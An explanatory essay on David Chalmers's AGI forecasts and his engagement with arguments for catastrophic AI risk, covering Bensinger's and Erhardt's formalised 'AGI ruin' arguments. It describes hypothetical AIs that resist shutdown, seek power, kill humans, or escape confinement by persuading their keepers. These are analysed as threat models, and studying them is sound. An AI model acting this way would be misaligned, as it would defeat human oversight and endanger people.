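# David Chalmers on AGI timelines and catastrophic AI risk since ChatGPT

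## What Chalmers forecast before ChatGPT, and how he hedged it

David Chalmers is an Australian-born philosopher of mind at New York University who named the "hard problem" of consciousness, which is to explain why brain processes come with experience. He took his PhD in the AI laboratory of Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, and started thinking there in the early 1990s about machines that design better machines. After OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, he came to think that AI progress had exceeded his expectations, and he grew more pessimistic about what such machines might do to humanity. The best record of his earlier views is a long paper from 2010.

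### The 2010 argument

*The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) grew out of a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit in New York. People used the word "singularity" in several senses, and Chalmers used it to mean an intelligence explosion, an idea he took from the statistician I. J. Good. Good had reasoned in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that beat humans at every intellectual activity would design a better machine than any human could. That machine would design a better one still, and so on.

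Chalmers wanted to lay this out in premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false. He defined three levels. "AI", in his usage, is a system at least as intelligent as an average human (most people now call this human-level AI). "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then goes:

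1. Human-level AI will arrive before long, absent defeaters.
2. Once it exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So superintelligence will arrive before too long, absent defeaters.

He stipulated that "intelligence" here concerns only behaviour, meaning the outputs a system produces and is disposed to produce. This sidesteps an objection from the philosophers John Searle and Ned Block, who held that even a perfect emulation of a brain might have no mind. A machine with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it understood or felt anything.

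He gave two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that such an emulation would count as AI. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers with foresight ought to be able to produce it faster. He later put less weight on the evolutionary argument. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom had pointed out that intelligence may evolve only by extraordinary luck, and that any beings who ask the question will be on a planet where intelligence did evolve.

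The second premise depends on whether the method that first produces AI is "extendible", meaning easy to improve. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible, and a more accurate brain emulation is just a more accurate copy of a human. Machine learning and artificial evolution seem extendible, since people keep improving the algorithms.

The argument depends most on its third premise. Call the first AI+ system AI₁ and its creator AI₀, and let δ be the difference in intelligence between them. If every system in the series can build a successor at least δ more intelligent than itself, then by induction the series eventually passes any fixed level of intelligence, including superintelligence. This assumes what Chalmers called a proportionality thesis, that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems.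 Suppose the thesis fails, and a 10% gain in one generation leads to a gain of only 5% in the next, then 2.5%, and so on. The total gain then levels off at about 21%, far less than the gap between a human and a mouse.

Chalmers answered this worry by saying that small differences in design ability seem to produce large differences in what gets designed. His example was Alan Turing, who was not far above the average human in ability but designed the computer, while the average human designs nothing of importance. This intuition rests on one famous case, and Chalmers did not claim otherwise. In *The singularity: A reply to commentators*, a later answer to 26 commentaries on the paper, Chalmers (2012) wrote that the success of his arguments may depend largely on the proportionality thesis and the structure of the space of possible intelligences, and that he was mildly disappointed that no commentator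 had focused on them.

Chalmers also built a version of the argument for readers who doubt that "intelligence" names a single thing. It requires only a self-amplifying capacity G (programming ability, say), meaning that systems with more of it can build systems with still more, and a capacity H that people care about and that rises with G. If each generation multiplies G by 1.1, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations. Whether a particular capacity rises with G is an open question, though Chalmers thought scientific ability a likelier candidate than happiness.

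### The forecast and its hedges

The argument gives only very loose dates. Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, though he thought "within years" would not be unreasonable for the later steps. A superintelligence that arrived in 2250 would still fit his prediction. He chose the long timescale to make the prediction conservative while keeping it close enough to be interesting.

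The phrase "absent defeaters" is the other large hedge. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. This definition is narrower than "anything that would prevent a singularity", which would have made the conclusion trivial. Some defeaters are situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of resources. Others are motivational. People might decide that a singularity would be bad and block the research, or AI+ systems might see no advantage in building their own successors. Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely reason for the explosion to fail, though he found it far from obvious that there would be any. When he raised the subject with cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's academy, their consensus was that the American government would not try to prevent AI+, because a foreign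 power might then build it first.

Chalmers gave his own forecast separately, in two sentences. He said he would be "surprised" if human-level AI arrived within three decades, by about 2040, but he put the probability that it would arrive before 2100 at "somewhere over one-half".

Only the second of these is a number, and it is a lower bound. "Surprised" could mean 20% or 5%, so any percentage assigned to it is the reader's guess. Chalmers qualifies his premises with "absent defeaters", but not his numerical credence. On a plain reading, he thought human-level AI more likely than not this century even after allowing for wars and bans. He gave no personal date for superintelligence.

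His forecast was cautious compared with the ones he cited. Good had predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. In 1993, the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030. In 1996, Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a young writer on the subject, predicted a singularity by 2021, though Chalmers noted that Yudkowsky had since dropped the estimate. In 2005, the inventor Ray Kurzweil put human-level AI at 2030. These are forecasts of different things, and Good's had already failed by the time Chalmers wrote.

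Chalmers forecast a later date mainly because some of these forecasters, Yudkowsky in particular, had extrapolated from the growth of computer hardware, while he thought the bottleneck was software. He wrote that AI required the right algorithms and that "no-one has come close to finding them yet". Kurzweil instead based his date on estimates of when people could emulate a whole brain, and Chalmers believed most neuroscientists considered those estimates too optimistic. He also cited the field's record, in which pioneers of one method after another had made hopeful predictions that failed. Many of those predictions had not been obviously unreasonable at the time, and he took their failure as a reason to trust such predictions less in general.

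Chalmers held the same position two years later, in his 2012 reply. He granted that the distance between existing systems and human-level AI might cast doubt on forecasts of years and perhaps of decades, but said it did little to undermine a forecast of centuries. He also estimated how long brain emulation would take. By 2100, people would probably be able to simulate individual cells and their connections very well. Another century should be enough to capture the rest of the brain's relevant structure, and he allowed a further century for the body and its surroundings. He called these "seat-of-the-pants estimates". He was prepared to defend a path this slow because his argument holds even if emulation takes 300 years and every quicker route fails.

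### Dangers, benefits and the question of values

Chalmers was less definite about the outcome. He declined to settle whether an intelligence explosion would be good or bad overall, partly because he thought the values were as uncertain as the facts. The potential benefits he listed included a cure for all known diseases, an end to poverty and extraordinary scientific advances. The dangers included the end of the human race, an arms race of warring machines and the power to destroy the planet. He thought it would plausibly be bad from a human point of view if nonhuman systems replaced humanity altogether, but he allowed that there is a case for calling this objectively good, at least if the value of a life depends on its intelligence and complexity.

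Chalmers did insist that even a small chance of a singularity makes it worth thinking about how to influence the result. In his 2012 reply, he argued that given even a 1% chance of a singularity in the next century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it. The 1% was a hypothetical threshold, not his estimate of the chance of a singularity, let alone of extinction.

In his 2010 paper, Chalmers wrote that people should expect disaster if a powerful AI+ or AI++ has the wrong values, even if those values are not hostile. If a system valued scientific progress but was neutral about human existence, "we cannot expect humans to survive in the long run". He recommended developing early systems inside simulated worlds, cut off from information about humans, but thought a superintelligence that wanted to get out almost certainly would, if only by persuading its keepers to release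 it. He preferred that humans join the superintelligences by gradually moving their own minds onto computers and then enhancing them.

So a great deal depends on what a superintelligence would value, which Chalmers discussed by comparing the views of David Hume and Immanuel Kant. Hume held that reason does not fix values, so a system could want anything, however intelligent and rational it was. Kant held that some values are more rational than others, and that a fully rational being would be fully moral. If Kant was right, and if intelligence goes along with rationality, then an intelligence explosion should bring a "morality explosion", and superintelligent systems would presumably be benign.

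There are several ways to reject the Kantian argument. A system might be intelligent without being rational. Kant's idea of rationality may already include morality, in which case a machine could be brilliant without being rational in his sense. Or Kant may have been wrong. Even a weaker Kantian view could help or harm safety, because a system clever enough to see that its designers' values were irrational might reject them, and the designers would lose whatever control they had hoped to exert by choosing those values. Chalmers leaned towards Hume's view, which is less comforting, but said he could not be certain.

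Chalmers gave no probability of extinction in the paper. The closest he came was the conditional claim above, that wrong values in a powerful system would mean disaster, but he did not say how likely wrong values were.

### The last statements before ChatGPT

Chalmers made his clearest later statement on timing in March 2019, in a public debate with the philosopher Daniel Dennett in Brooklyn. Brockman (2019) moderated the debate and published the transcript as *Is Superintelligence Impossible?* Chalmers called recent advances amazing but limited. He said human-level general intelligence was "not happening in the next twenty years", but "maybe" this century. He thought superintelligence was possible, but did not expect it within twenty or fifty years.

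Twenty years from 2019 is 2039, and thirty years from 2010 is 2040, so Chalmers's earliest plausible date had shifted by no more than a year. The first wave of deep learning came between the two forecasts. It included AlphaGo, DeepMind's program that learned to play Go better than any human, which Chalmers discussed with admiration that evening. "Maybe" sounds weaker than "somewhere over one-half", but one word on a stage is poor evidence that he had become more doubtful.

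His long-term view had not changed either. He told the audience that AI might not change lives completely in the next twenty years, but that in 200 it would probably transform everything. That June he gave The New York Times an interview on virtual reality and AI, headlined *‘There’s Just No Doubt That It Will Change the World’* (2019).

His worries in the debate were more practical than in 2010. Dennett wanted people to build intelligent tools and leave the decisions to humans. Chalmers liked the idea but doubted it would last, because armies and financial firms would have strong incentives to remove slow humans from their decision-making. Those ordinary incentives worried him more than malicious machines did. He had attended a conference at Asilomar, California, that drew up 23 principles for AI, including one on avoiding an arms race. He asked what such a principle would be worth once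 the Americans and the Chinese were competing.

In *Philosophers On GPT-3*, Chalmers (2020) recalled the letter puzzles that Hofstadter's students had used as a test of intelligence: if abc goes to abd, what does iijjkk go to? His fellow student Melanie Mitchell had spent years writing a program, Copycat, to solve them. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 did a reasonable job without special training, answering iijjll, though Copycat was still better. GPT-3 fascinated Chalmers because it suggested "a potential mindless path" to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do the full range of human intellectual work.

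In 2010 Chalmers had argued for a late date because nobody had the algorithms and more hardware would not supply them. The Psychology of Technology Institute noted in *How GPT-3 Can Make Us More Human* that GPT-3 worked on the same principle as GPT-2 but had 117 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). If scale could account for GPT-3's abilities, hardware trends were a better guide than Chalmers had allowed. He did not draw that conclusion or give a date in the passage on the mindless path. He remarked that the singularity was "not here yet".

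## How soon human-level AI may arrive: his statements since ChatGPT

Since ChatGPT came out, Chalmers has said several times that AI is moving faster than he expected. He does not appear to have given a new date or probability for human-level AI. The only forecast he has put numbers on since then is about conscious AI, which is distinct from human-level AI.

### The June 2026 interview

Chalmers spoke about timing at greatest length in *The AI End Game* (2026), the June 2 episode of Chris Hayes's podcast *Why Is This Happening?* Most of the conversation was about whether chatbots are conscious. A GitHub user posted an unofficial transcript of the video version, *Are you a ‘PHILOSOPHICAL ZOMBIE’?* (2026). The transcript is "lightly cleaned", and its timestamps run four minutes past the end of the 52-minute podcast, so its wording is probably close to what he said but not exact.

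Near the end, Hayes described two possible futures. Progress might continue as companies add computing power, or it might stall, as neural networks seemed to do in the 1990s. Hayes assumed Chalmers expected the first, and Chalmers answered "I think so". He added that as a student he would have said human-level AI might not happen for a hundred years. He thought the problem was extremely difficult but expected people to solve it eventually. He said progress over the last 15 years had been much faster than he and many others expected, and people were now seriously asking whether human-level AI could arrive in the next five years.

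In that last remark, Chalmers reported a question that other people are asking and didn't answer it. We can't conclude from it that he expects AGI by 2031, or tell whether he would put the chance at 10% or 60%. It also isn't quite clear what he meant by "it", since he had just mentioned both AI as intelligent as a human and AI that is conscious like a human. Still, the remark is weak evidence that his view has changed. In 2019 he flatly ruled out human-level general intelligence within twenty years, and someone who still believed that would probably have objected to talk of five years.

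He was more definite about the present, saying that AI systems were already at least as good as an average human at "all kinds of things", including mathematics, coding, writing and even philosophy, and better than the average undergraduate or graduate student at most of them. In June he thought they were maybe not yet as good as the very best humans, but were getting there. On whether they would eventually be as intelligent as the best humans, or more so, at many of these things, he said "Definitely yes". This is his firmest statement on the subject, though he did not say when it would happen.

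He also told Why Is This Happening? that he thought the systems still fell short of passing for human. He recalled a chatbot that judges took for the human 74% of the time in a Turing test, in which a judge chats by text with a person and a machine and has to say which is the machine. But those conversations lasted five minutes, and the judges were random people from the internet. He expected an expert with two hours to still notice differences.

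### Other remarks since 2022

Two earlier statements show him revising in the same direction. The first is a July 2023 afterword to his paper *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (Chalmers, 2023). He had compared GPT-3's conversation to that of a sophisticated child, but now wrote that GPT-4's often seemed on a par with a knowledgeable young adult's. Since progress had been faster than expected, he thought it "reasonable to shorten expected timelines" and said the paper's predictions about machine consciousness might be somewhat conservative, though the reason he gave was not specific to consciousness.

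The second is WashU's *Q&A*, an interview that Washington University in St. Louis published before he gave a talk there. It seems to date from 2024, because he mentions questioning GPT-3 "about four years ago". He said that language models were the first systems for which a comparison with human-level intelligence was a serious question, though they still fell short in many ways. He added that a machine passing the Turing test had once been unthinkable but was now "thinkable, maybe even happening". He gave no date for human-level AI in this interview either.

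Chalmers discusses the intelligence explosion and the problem of aligning AGI with human goals in an interview with Machine Learning Street Talk, a video series on AI. He gave the interview in April 2022, before ChatGPT, so it belongs with his earlier views.

### The forecast about conscious AI

On November 28, 2022, two days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Chalmers spoke in New Orleans at NeurIPS, a large annual machine learning conference. That June, Google engineer Blake Lemoine had said that the company's language model LaMDA was conscious, and Chalmers asked what would count as evidence for or against such a claim. The line "Credence in 2032 AI consciousness: >20%?" appears near the end of his slides, *Could a Large Language Model Be Conscious?* (Chalmers, 2022). MIT Technology Review's *Minds of machines* later reported this as a chance "above one in five". Chalmers told the magazine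 that few people dismissed the estimate to his face. AI experts spent the next several days discussing it with him, some excited and others horrified.

By consciousness he means subjective experience. A system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system. The published paper reaches its figure in two stages, and the first concerns the language models of 2022. Chalmers listed six things that consciousness might require and that those models arguably lacked:

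- biology
- senses and a body
- models of the world and of itself
- recurrent processing, meaning feedback loops inside the system
- a global workspace, a central clearing house that makes information available to the system's other parts
- unified agency, meaning stable goals and beliefs of its own

He wrote that, on mainstream assumptions, it would be reasonable to give each of these six at least a one-in-three chance of being necessary for consciousness. If they were independent, the chance that consciousness requires none of them would be at most (2/3)⁶, or about 9%. The figure rises because they aren't independent, but falls because there may be other requirements nobody has thought of. He put the chance that such models were conscious at somewhere under 10%.

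The second stage looks ten years ahead. Engineers cannot give a language model biology, but they were already working on the other five, and Chalmers knew of simple systems that had most of them. So he reasoned as follows:

1. There is a better than 50% chance that within a decade people will build systems with all five, whose behaviour seems comparable to that of animals we take to be conscious.
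2. If people build such systems, there is at least a 50% chance that the systems will be conscious.
3. Multiplying the two gives 25% or more.

Multiplying the two figures is valid because the second is conditional on the first. It is much harder to say whether 50% is the right figure for step 2. If there is a one-in-three chance that consciousness requires biology, that figure cannot be above two-thirds. A figure of 50% then leaves a one-in-four chance that something else is missing if biology is not required. That seems a small allowance, given that there is no agreed theory of consciousness.

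Chalmers said that nobody should take the numbers too seriously, and called reading much into them "specious precision". They describe what a person could reasonably believe on mainstream assumptions, but he added in a footnote that his own views would give somewhat higher chances of consciousness in both current and future systems. The slides' "above 20%" and the paper's "25% or more" are both lower bounds, so they do not conflict.

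These forecasts are about machine consciousness, not AGI. The paper treats consciousness as in some respects a lower bar than human-level intelligence, since most researchers think that mice are conscious. Chalmers set engineers the target of building a system with the capacities of a mouse. In the talk the target had been a fish, and he changed it partly because more people are confident that mice are conscious. A machine with a mouse's abilities could satisfy his forecast in 2032 without being able to do office work. His conclusion allows for this, saying that within a decade there may well be serious candidates for consciousness "even if we don't have human-level artificial general intelligence".

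A system could also reach human-level AI without being conscious, because his 2010 definition concerns only behaviour. One sentence in the paper might suggest otherwise, since it describes conscious AI as a step on the path to human-level AGI. If read strictly, it would make AGI by 2032 less likely than conscious AI by 2032. But by 2026 he was describing systems that match average people at many intellectual tasks, and he reported a consensus that those systems are not conscious. The 25% figure is therefore neither a lower nor an upper limit on his credence in AGI.

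In the Hayes interview, Chalmers gave a longer-range forecast about AI consciousness. He suspected it was "very likely" that in 50 years there will be AI systems that people commonly recognise as conscious, which is partly a prediction about public opinion. He was only "tentatively inclined" to say that systems as intelligent as the best humans would really be conscious.

### How the 2010 forecast looks now

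In 2010 Chalmers said he would be surprised by human-level AI before about 2040, and put the chance of it before 2100 at over one-half. He remembers holding a similar view as a doctoral student in the early 1990s, when a hundred years away meant the 2090s. So his expectations seem to have changed little in the two decades before 2010, and a good deal since. He hasn't said how much sooner he now expects it. If he gives real weight to the five-year question he mentioned to Hayes, he can no longer think arrival before 2040 would be surprising, but that he gives it such weight is an inference from one remark.

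The threshold has also changed, which makes his old and new statements hard to compare. The 2010 forecast was for a system at least as intelligent as an average human. His "definitely yes" in 2026 was about equalling or beating the best humans "at many of these things". That sounds closer to what he used to call AI+, but AI+ is supposed to be more intelligent than any human overall. A system that beat the best humans at mathematics, coding, writing and philosophy would be far more general than the chess programs that passed them long ago, but it still might not be better at everything else.

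Chalmers's view of the bottleneck in AI has changed most. In 2010 he thought it was software, not hardware. In 2026 he told Hayes that neural networks had needed more computing power: "We just had to wait until there was enough compute". He recalled writing articles on them in the early 1990s, when people urged him to work on them instead of consciousness. Then "the bottom fell out", and the area was fairly inactive for 10 or 15 years. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, who had never given up on the method, and a couple of his students built a network that classified images better than any earlier system. Its basic architecture was similar to ones that researchers had used for some time, and Chalmers said the big difference was computing power.

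If that is right, something close to the needed algorithm already existed in 2010, though he did not say so himself or mention the 2010 paper. In the same interview he also described software advances in how developers trained these systems. They used human feedback to make ChatGPT helpful, and later rewarded models for better answers in mathematics and coding. It would therefore be too strong to say that he now thinks only hardware matters.

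Has human-level AI, in the 2010 sense, already arrived? On a loose reading it nearly has. A system that does mathematics, writes code and discusses philosophy at least as well as the average person is most of what that definition seems to ask for, and Chalmers said in June that such systems exist. On a stricter reading, where the system has to manage whatever an average person can, it has not. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, summarised a conversation from late November between two AI researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil. Erdil's predictions for 2027 include AIs that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed, which implies that he thinks they can't do so yet. (Whether folding laundry is a matter of intelligence is debatable, but the 2010 definition was about behaviour, and most people can do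 it.)

Erdil's median date for full automation, a harder target than matching the average human, is 2040. Erdil was the more cautious of the two, since Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Chalmers would once have found even human-level AI by 2040 surprisingly early. Chalmers's forecast looks too late, though it could still come true on the strict reading. The other half of the forecast, that human-level AI would more likely than not arrive before 2100, looks good and perhaps too cautious.

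Scoring the forecast properly would require a number in place of "surprised". The usual method subtracts the forecaster's probability from 1 if the event happened or from 0 if it did not, then squares the result, so lower scores are better. As an example with invented numbers, suppose "surprised" meant a 15% chance by 2040 and everyone agrees that human-level AI arrived in 2031. Chalmers would score (1 − 0.15)², or 0.72, and someone who had said 50% would score 0.25. If 2040 passed without human-level AI, Chalmers would score 0.02 and the other forecaster would still score 0.25.

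The result depends heavily on the translation. His penalty for a 2031 arrival would be 0.90 at 5% and 0.64 at 20%. One bad score also doesn't show that a forecast was unreasonable, since things with a 15% chance do happen. Over a long series of such questions, someone who always said 15% would beat someone who always said 50% if fewer than about a third of the events occurred, but the arrival of human-level AI is only one event to score.

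### Whether superintelligence would follow

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad attacks the later steps of the 2010 argument, which lead from human-level AI to superintelligence. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may come close to human intelligence, but he doubts that its intelligence would then grow fast enough, and for long enough, to leave humans as far behind as humans have left mice.

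He gives several reasons. The claim is extraordinary, so it needs extraordinary evidence. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. For example, American regulators approved over forty drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Bottlenecks also slow the whole process. If a tenth of an algorithm's running time can't be reduced, speeding up the rest can make it at most ten times faster. Finally, chips face physical limits, such as heat and the size of atoms.

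Thorstad's fifth reason is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the computing power behind it. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential increases in computing power have brought roughly linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had kept pace, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent over that period, and he asks what that could even mean.

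These doubts bear on Chalmers's proportionality thesis. He had already conceded that the explosion would stall if gains shrank fast enough from one generation to the next, and Thorstad gives reasons to expect them to shrink in roughly that way. Thorstad also criticizes the example of Turing. It comes from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made, so it is weak evidence about the hundredth round of improvement. It also conflates intelligence with the ability to design things, since many of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than he was and designed no computers. Chalmers could speak only of design ability instead of intelligence, as his paper allows, but then it is unclear that Turing's machines had any design ability, or that Turing's own was only slightly above average.

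These seem like good objections to the Turing example, but the wider case against explosive growth is weaker. Chalmers does not appear to have answered that case, but Carl Shulman had addressed similar evidence about chips in *Carl Shulman on Dwarkesh Podcast June 2023* (2023). Shulman accepted that each doubling of computer performance is harder than the last, and asked how much harder.

By Thorstad's figures, the productivity of chip research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, so keeping up the pace took about eighteen times the effort, or a little over four doublings. Over the same period, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, at one doubling every two years. Each doubling of effort therefore produced roughly five doublings of output. If AI systems did the research, and doubling the hardware doubled the research effort, growth would speed up for as long as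 each doubling of effort produced more than one doubling of output, even though ideas were getting harder to find. So falling research productivity is not enough by itself to rule out an intelligence explosion. This does not refute Thorstad, because the calculation covers transistors rather than intelligence, and someone still has to build the factories.

Thorstad's argument has much less force against human-level AI, or against Chalmers's "definitely yes". Thorstad allows that diminishing returns may not be a severe threat to research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. Such research might be enough to get from today's systems to ones that match the best mathematicians and programmers, and people could do it without help from self-improving machines. Erdil and Kokotajlo argued about an intermediate case, an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AIs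 more competent than any human expert. According to Patel, Erdil puts the chance at around 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. These AIs would be AI+ in the terms of the 2010 paper, so they could arrive on Kokotajlo's schedule even if Thorstad is right that nothing as far above us as we are above mice would follow.

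## His 2023 request for an explicit argument that AGI will destroy humanity

In spring 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, Chalmers asked on Twitter whether there was a canonical source for "the argument for AGI ruin", preferably with explicit premises and a conclusion. "Ruin" here means that AGI kills everyone. The exact day is uncertain, but *AI #8: People Can Do Reasonable Things* (Mowshowitz, 2023), a weekly newsletter issue from around April 20, quoted the question. Chalmers wanted the kind of explicit argument he had given in 2010 for the intelligence explosion.

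### The exchange on Twitter

Chalmers probably took the phrase from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI alignment. By 2023 Yudkowsky was the best-known proponent of the view that AGI will probably kill everyone. According to Mowshowitz, many of that week's discussions started with a tweet in which Yudkowsky said that the argument for AGI ruin never relies on predicting one special path to disaster. On this view, ordinary paths all lead to disaster, and the supposed ways out are the special cases. Such a claim is hard to put into premises because it covers every path at once.

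Yudkowsky said there was no standard source because everyone arrives with different objections. Someone else recommended Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Rob Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, said that people who expect ruin reached that view from many lines of evidence rather than a crisp deduction, and that the considerations that weighed most vary from person to person. Chalmers answered that he would "totally settle for a complex probabilistic argument", though he would worry if the weights varied too much.

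In *Formulating the AI Doom Argument for Analytic Philosophers*, Jonathan Erhardt (2023) quotes other parts of the exchange and suggests that Chalmers and Yudkowsky partly talked past each other. Chalmers said more than once that he could not see how the points fitted together. He saw plenty of relevant considerations but "no clear central chain of reasoning", and Yudkowsky responded with lists of considerations. Even if every item on such a list were true, the list would not answer Chalmers, who wanted to know which items the conclusion depends on.

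Erhardt reports that Chalmers then "came up with a suggestion himself". Neither Erhardt nor Bensinger reproduces it, and it does not seem to have circulated outside Twitter. Chalmers might only have been reconstructing other people's reasoning, rather than giving an argument he accepted.

The request is no better as evidence of what he believed. People ask for the premises of an argument when they accept its conclusion and want the case stated clearly, but also when they doubt the conclusion and want to find the weak step. In the remarks that Mowshowitz, Bensinger and Erhardt quote, Chalmers neither endorses nor rejects the claim that AGI will kill everyone, and he gives no probability. He thought the argument deserved a proper statement and had not yet found one.

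Mowshowitz, who shares Yudkowsky's worry, thought Chalmers had a point. He called the reasons people gave for not having a standard statement "excuses". He wrote that, given the stakes, there should be a canonical explanation at every level of complexity, adaptable to the premises a reader already accepted.

### Bensinger's five premises

In *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, Bensinger (2023) tried to supply the argument Chalmers had asked for. He published the post on May 7 as his own attempt, without waiting for his colleagues at MIRI to endorse it.

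The argument is about "STEM-level AGI", meaning AI with the basic mental machinery to reason about all the hard sciences as well as humans do. Bensinger did not think GPT-4 qualified. When a commenter called the definition ambiguous, he said he wanted it to include running experiments and using physical tools, so a system that only proved theorems would fall short. "Early" systems are those that someone builds within five years of the moment when a developer correctly recognises that it could have a working one within a year. In condensed form, the argument runs:

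1. **Instrumental pressures.** By strong default, STEM-level AGIs that understand their situation and do not value human survival for its own sake will want to kill all humans if they can.
2. **Value loading.** By strong default, STEM-level AGIs will not value human survival for its own sake.
3. **High early capabilities.** By strong default, developers will scale early STEM-level AGIs until they understand their situation and could kill everyone.
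4. **Conditional ruin.** If breakthroughs in alignment or global coordination are very unlikely to come before STEM-level AGI, then given premises 1 to 3, early STEM-level AGI will very likely kill everyone.
5. **Inadequacy.** Such breakthroughs are very unlikely to come in time.

The conclusion is that early STEM-level AGI will very likely kill everyone. Each of the first three premises is also conditional on there being no alignment breakthrough, and the third is conditional on there being no global coordination either.

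Bensinger divides the claim about instrumental pressures into three parts. The first is that AGIs will have goals, in the minimal sense that their outputs competently steer the world towards particular outcomes. Such a system needn't be conscious, have only one goal or keep the same goals over time. He expects AGIs to have goals because doing original science requires picking out the few useful thoughts from a vast number of useless ones. If a system is that strategic about its own thinking, he argues, it will be difficult to stop it from being strategic about the world.

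He then argues that almost any goal gives a system reasons to preserve itself and to acquire power and resources. Suppose an AI's goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Humans might switch it off, and they use matter and energy that could go into diamonds, so it would kill them if it found an easy and reliable enough way.

The last part is that even careful developers will struggle to remove these pressures from a system powerful enough for a "pivotal act", such as stopping anyone else from building a dangerous AGI. An AI that fetches coffee has a reason to avoid being shut down, since it can't fetch coffee once it is off. MIRI had tried and failed to define an agent that would let people shut it down but wouldn't try to get itself shut down.

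Bensinger's argument about value loading starts from an idea much like Hume's, that intelligence does not determine what a mind wants. He thinks it is nearly impossible to give one of the first AGIs all of humanity's core values. The fallback is to give it just enough of those values to prevent a catastrophe, but he expects that to fail too unless there is a breakthrough. A system's good understanding of human values does not much reassure him, because an AI that wanted only paperclips would also have reason to understand the humans around it.

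Bensinger's case for high early capabilities relies partly on how fast AI spreads. Other groups did not need ten years to match GPT-3, so even if the first developers are careful, someone careless will soon have the same technology. Having many AGIs would not help either, because if none of them cares about human survival, none has a reason to protect humans from the others.

The inadequacy premise is that breakthroughs are very unlikely, but in discussing it he only "weakly" predicts that there won't be any. He also admits that the premise is stronger than he needs, since a breakthrough could arrive and still not be enough. The claim that no *sufficient* breakthrough is likely would have been easier to defend, and the conclusion would still follow.

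Chalmers had asked for canonical cases for the premises, "esp 1, 2, and 5". Bensinger quotes this while collecting sources for his own first premise, as if the numbers matched. But Chalmers presumably wrote it before the post appeared, and Bensinger does not say which list Chalmers was referring to. It may have been an earlier version of the same five premises, or Chalmers's own suggested formulation. If the numbers do match, Chalmers was less interested in a case for the premise that early AGIs will be very capable, which would make sense, since he had already defended the idea of an intelligence explosion.

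Chalmers's 2010 warning about powerful systems that are neutral about human existence is close to the premise about instrumental pressures. He also leaned towards Hume's view of values, which implies only that intelligence does not automatically bring good values. Bensinger's argument further requires the premise that developers who try hard to instil safe goals will fail, which Hume's view does not imply.

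Chalmers first asked whether a canonical source existed, and the answer was more or less no. Bensinger says he knows of no good resource that fully captures MIRI's reasons for expecting AGIs to have goals, and he doesn't think MIRI has written a centralised argument for inadequacy. He links to dozens of essays instead.

### Erhardt's version

Five days later, on May 12, Erhardt posted an argument in 16 numbered steps, in the style analytic philosophers prefer. The argument is that a powerful AI will push the world towards outcomes that rank highly under its utility function, a rule that scores possible outcomes by how much an agent wants them. Most possible utility functions are hostile to human values, so an unreliable way of choosing one will most likely produce a hostile one. Developers will use gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks by small repeated corrections,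 which is unreliable. The conclusion is that they will most likely build a hostile AI.

Two further arguments support this chain. One is that resources are limited, so an AI that maximises one utility function uses up what others would need. The other is an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who passed on their genes, but humans ended up wanting other things that used to go along with reproduction. Erhardt thinks gradient descent is a similar process and expects it to miss its target in a similar way.

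Erhardt's version leaves out much of what Bensinger argues for. Erhardt assumes a powerful AI, gives no dates, and does not consider whether an alignment breakthrough or an international agreement might come in time. Erhardt concludes only that the AI would be hostile to human values, while Bensinger goes on to argue that everyone would die. But Erhardt includes a reason for expecting training to fail in the argument itself, where Bensinger mostly leaves such reasons to the essays he links to. Bensinger avoids utility functions, so his argument still applies to a system with messy or shifting goals.

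Erhardt warns that not all of his arguments are deductively valid. The step that most needs repair is the one from "most possible utility functions" to "most likely". A process can be unreliable without choosing at random from everything possible, just as a darts player who misses the bullseye nine times in ten still usually hits the board. To reach the conclusion, Erhardt would have to show that training misses by a wide margin, or that even near misses are disastrous. The analogy with evolution is some evidence for a wide miss, but it is a single case, and how closely gradient descent resembles natural selection is disputed.

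The argument from limited resources also needs more than a trade-off. Gardeners and footballers compete for the same park and mostly share it. As a MIRI paper that Bensinger cites explains, agents of similar ability have reasons to compromise and trade, but an agent with a large enough advantage can take what it wants. So Erhardt's argument needs a premise about capability after all, much like Bensinger's third.

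### From wanting resources to killing everyone

Both versions draw on the instrumental convergence thesis, which Bostrom set out in *Superintelligence*. It holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same intermediate goals, because these are useful for almost any final goal. Bensinger points out that his argument for ruin needs a stronger claim, *catastrophic* instrumental convergence, which holds that a wide range of goals would lead an AI to kill all humans, given the opportunity. An AI could want more computing power, or prefer not to be switched off, without having goals that would lead it to kill everyone.

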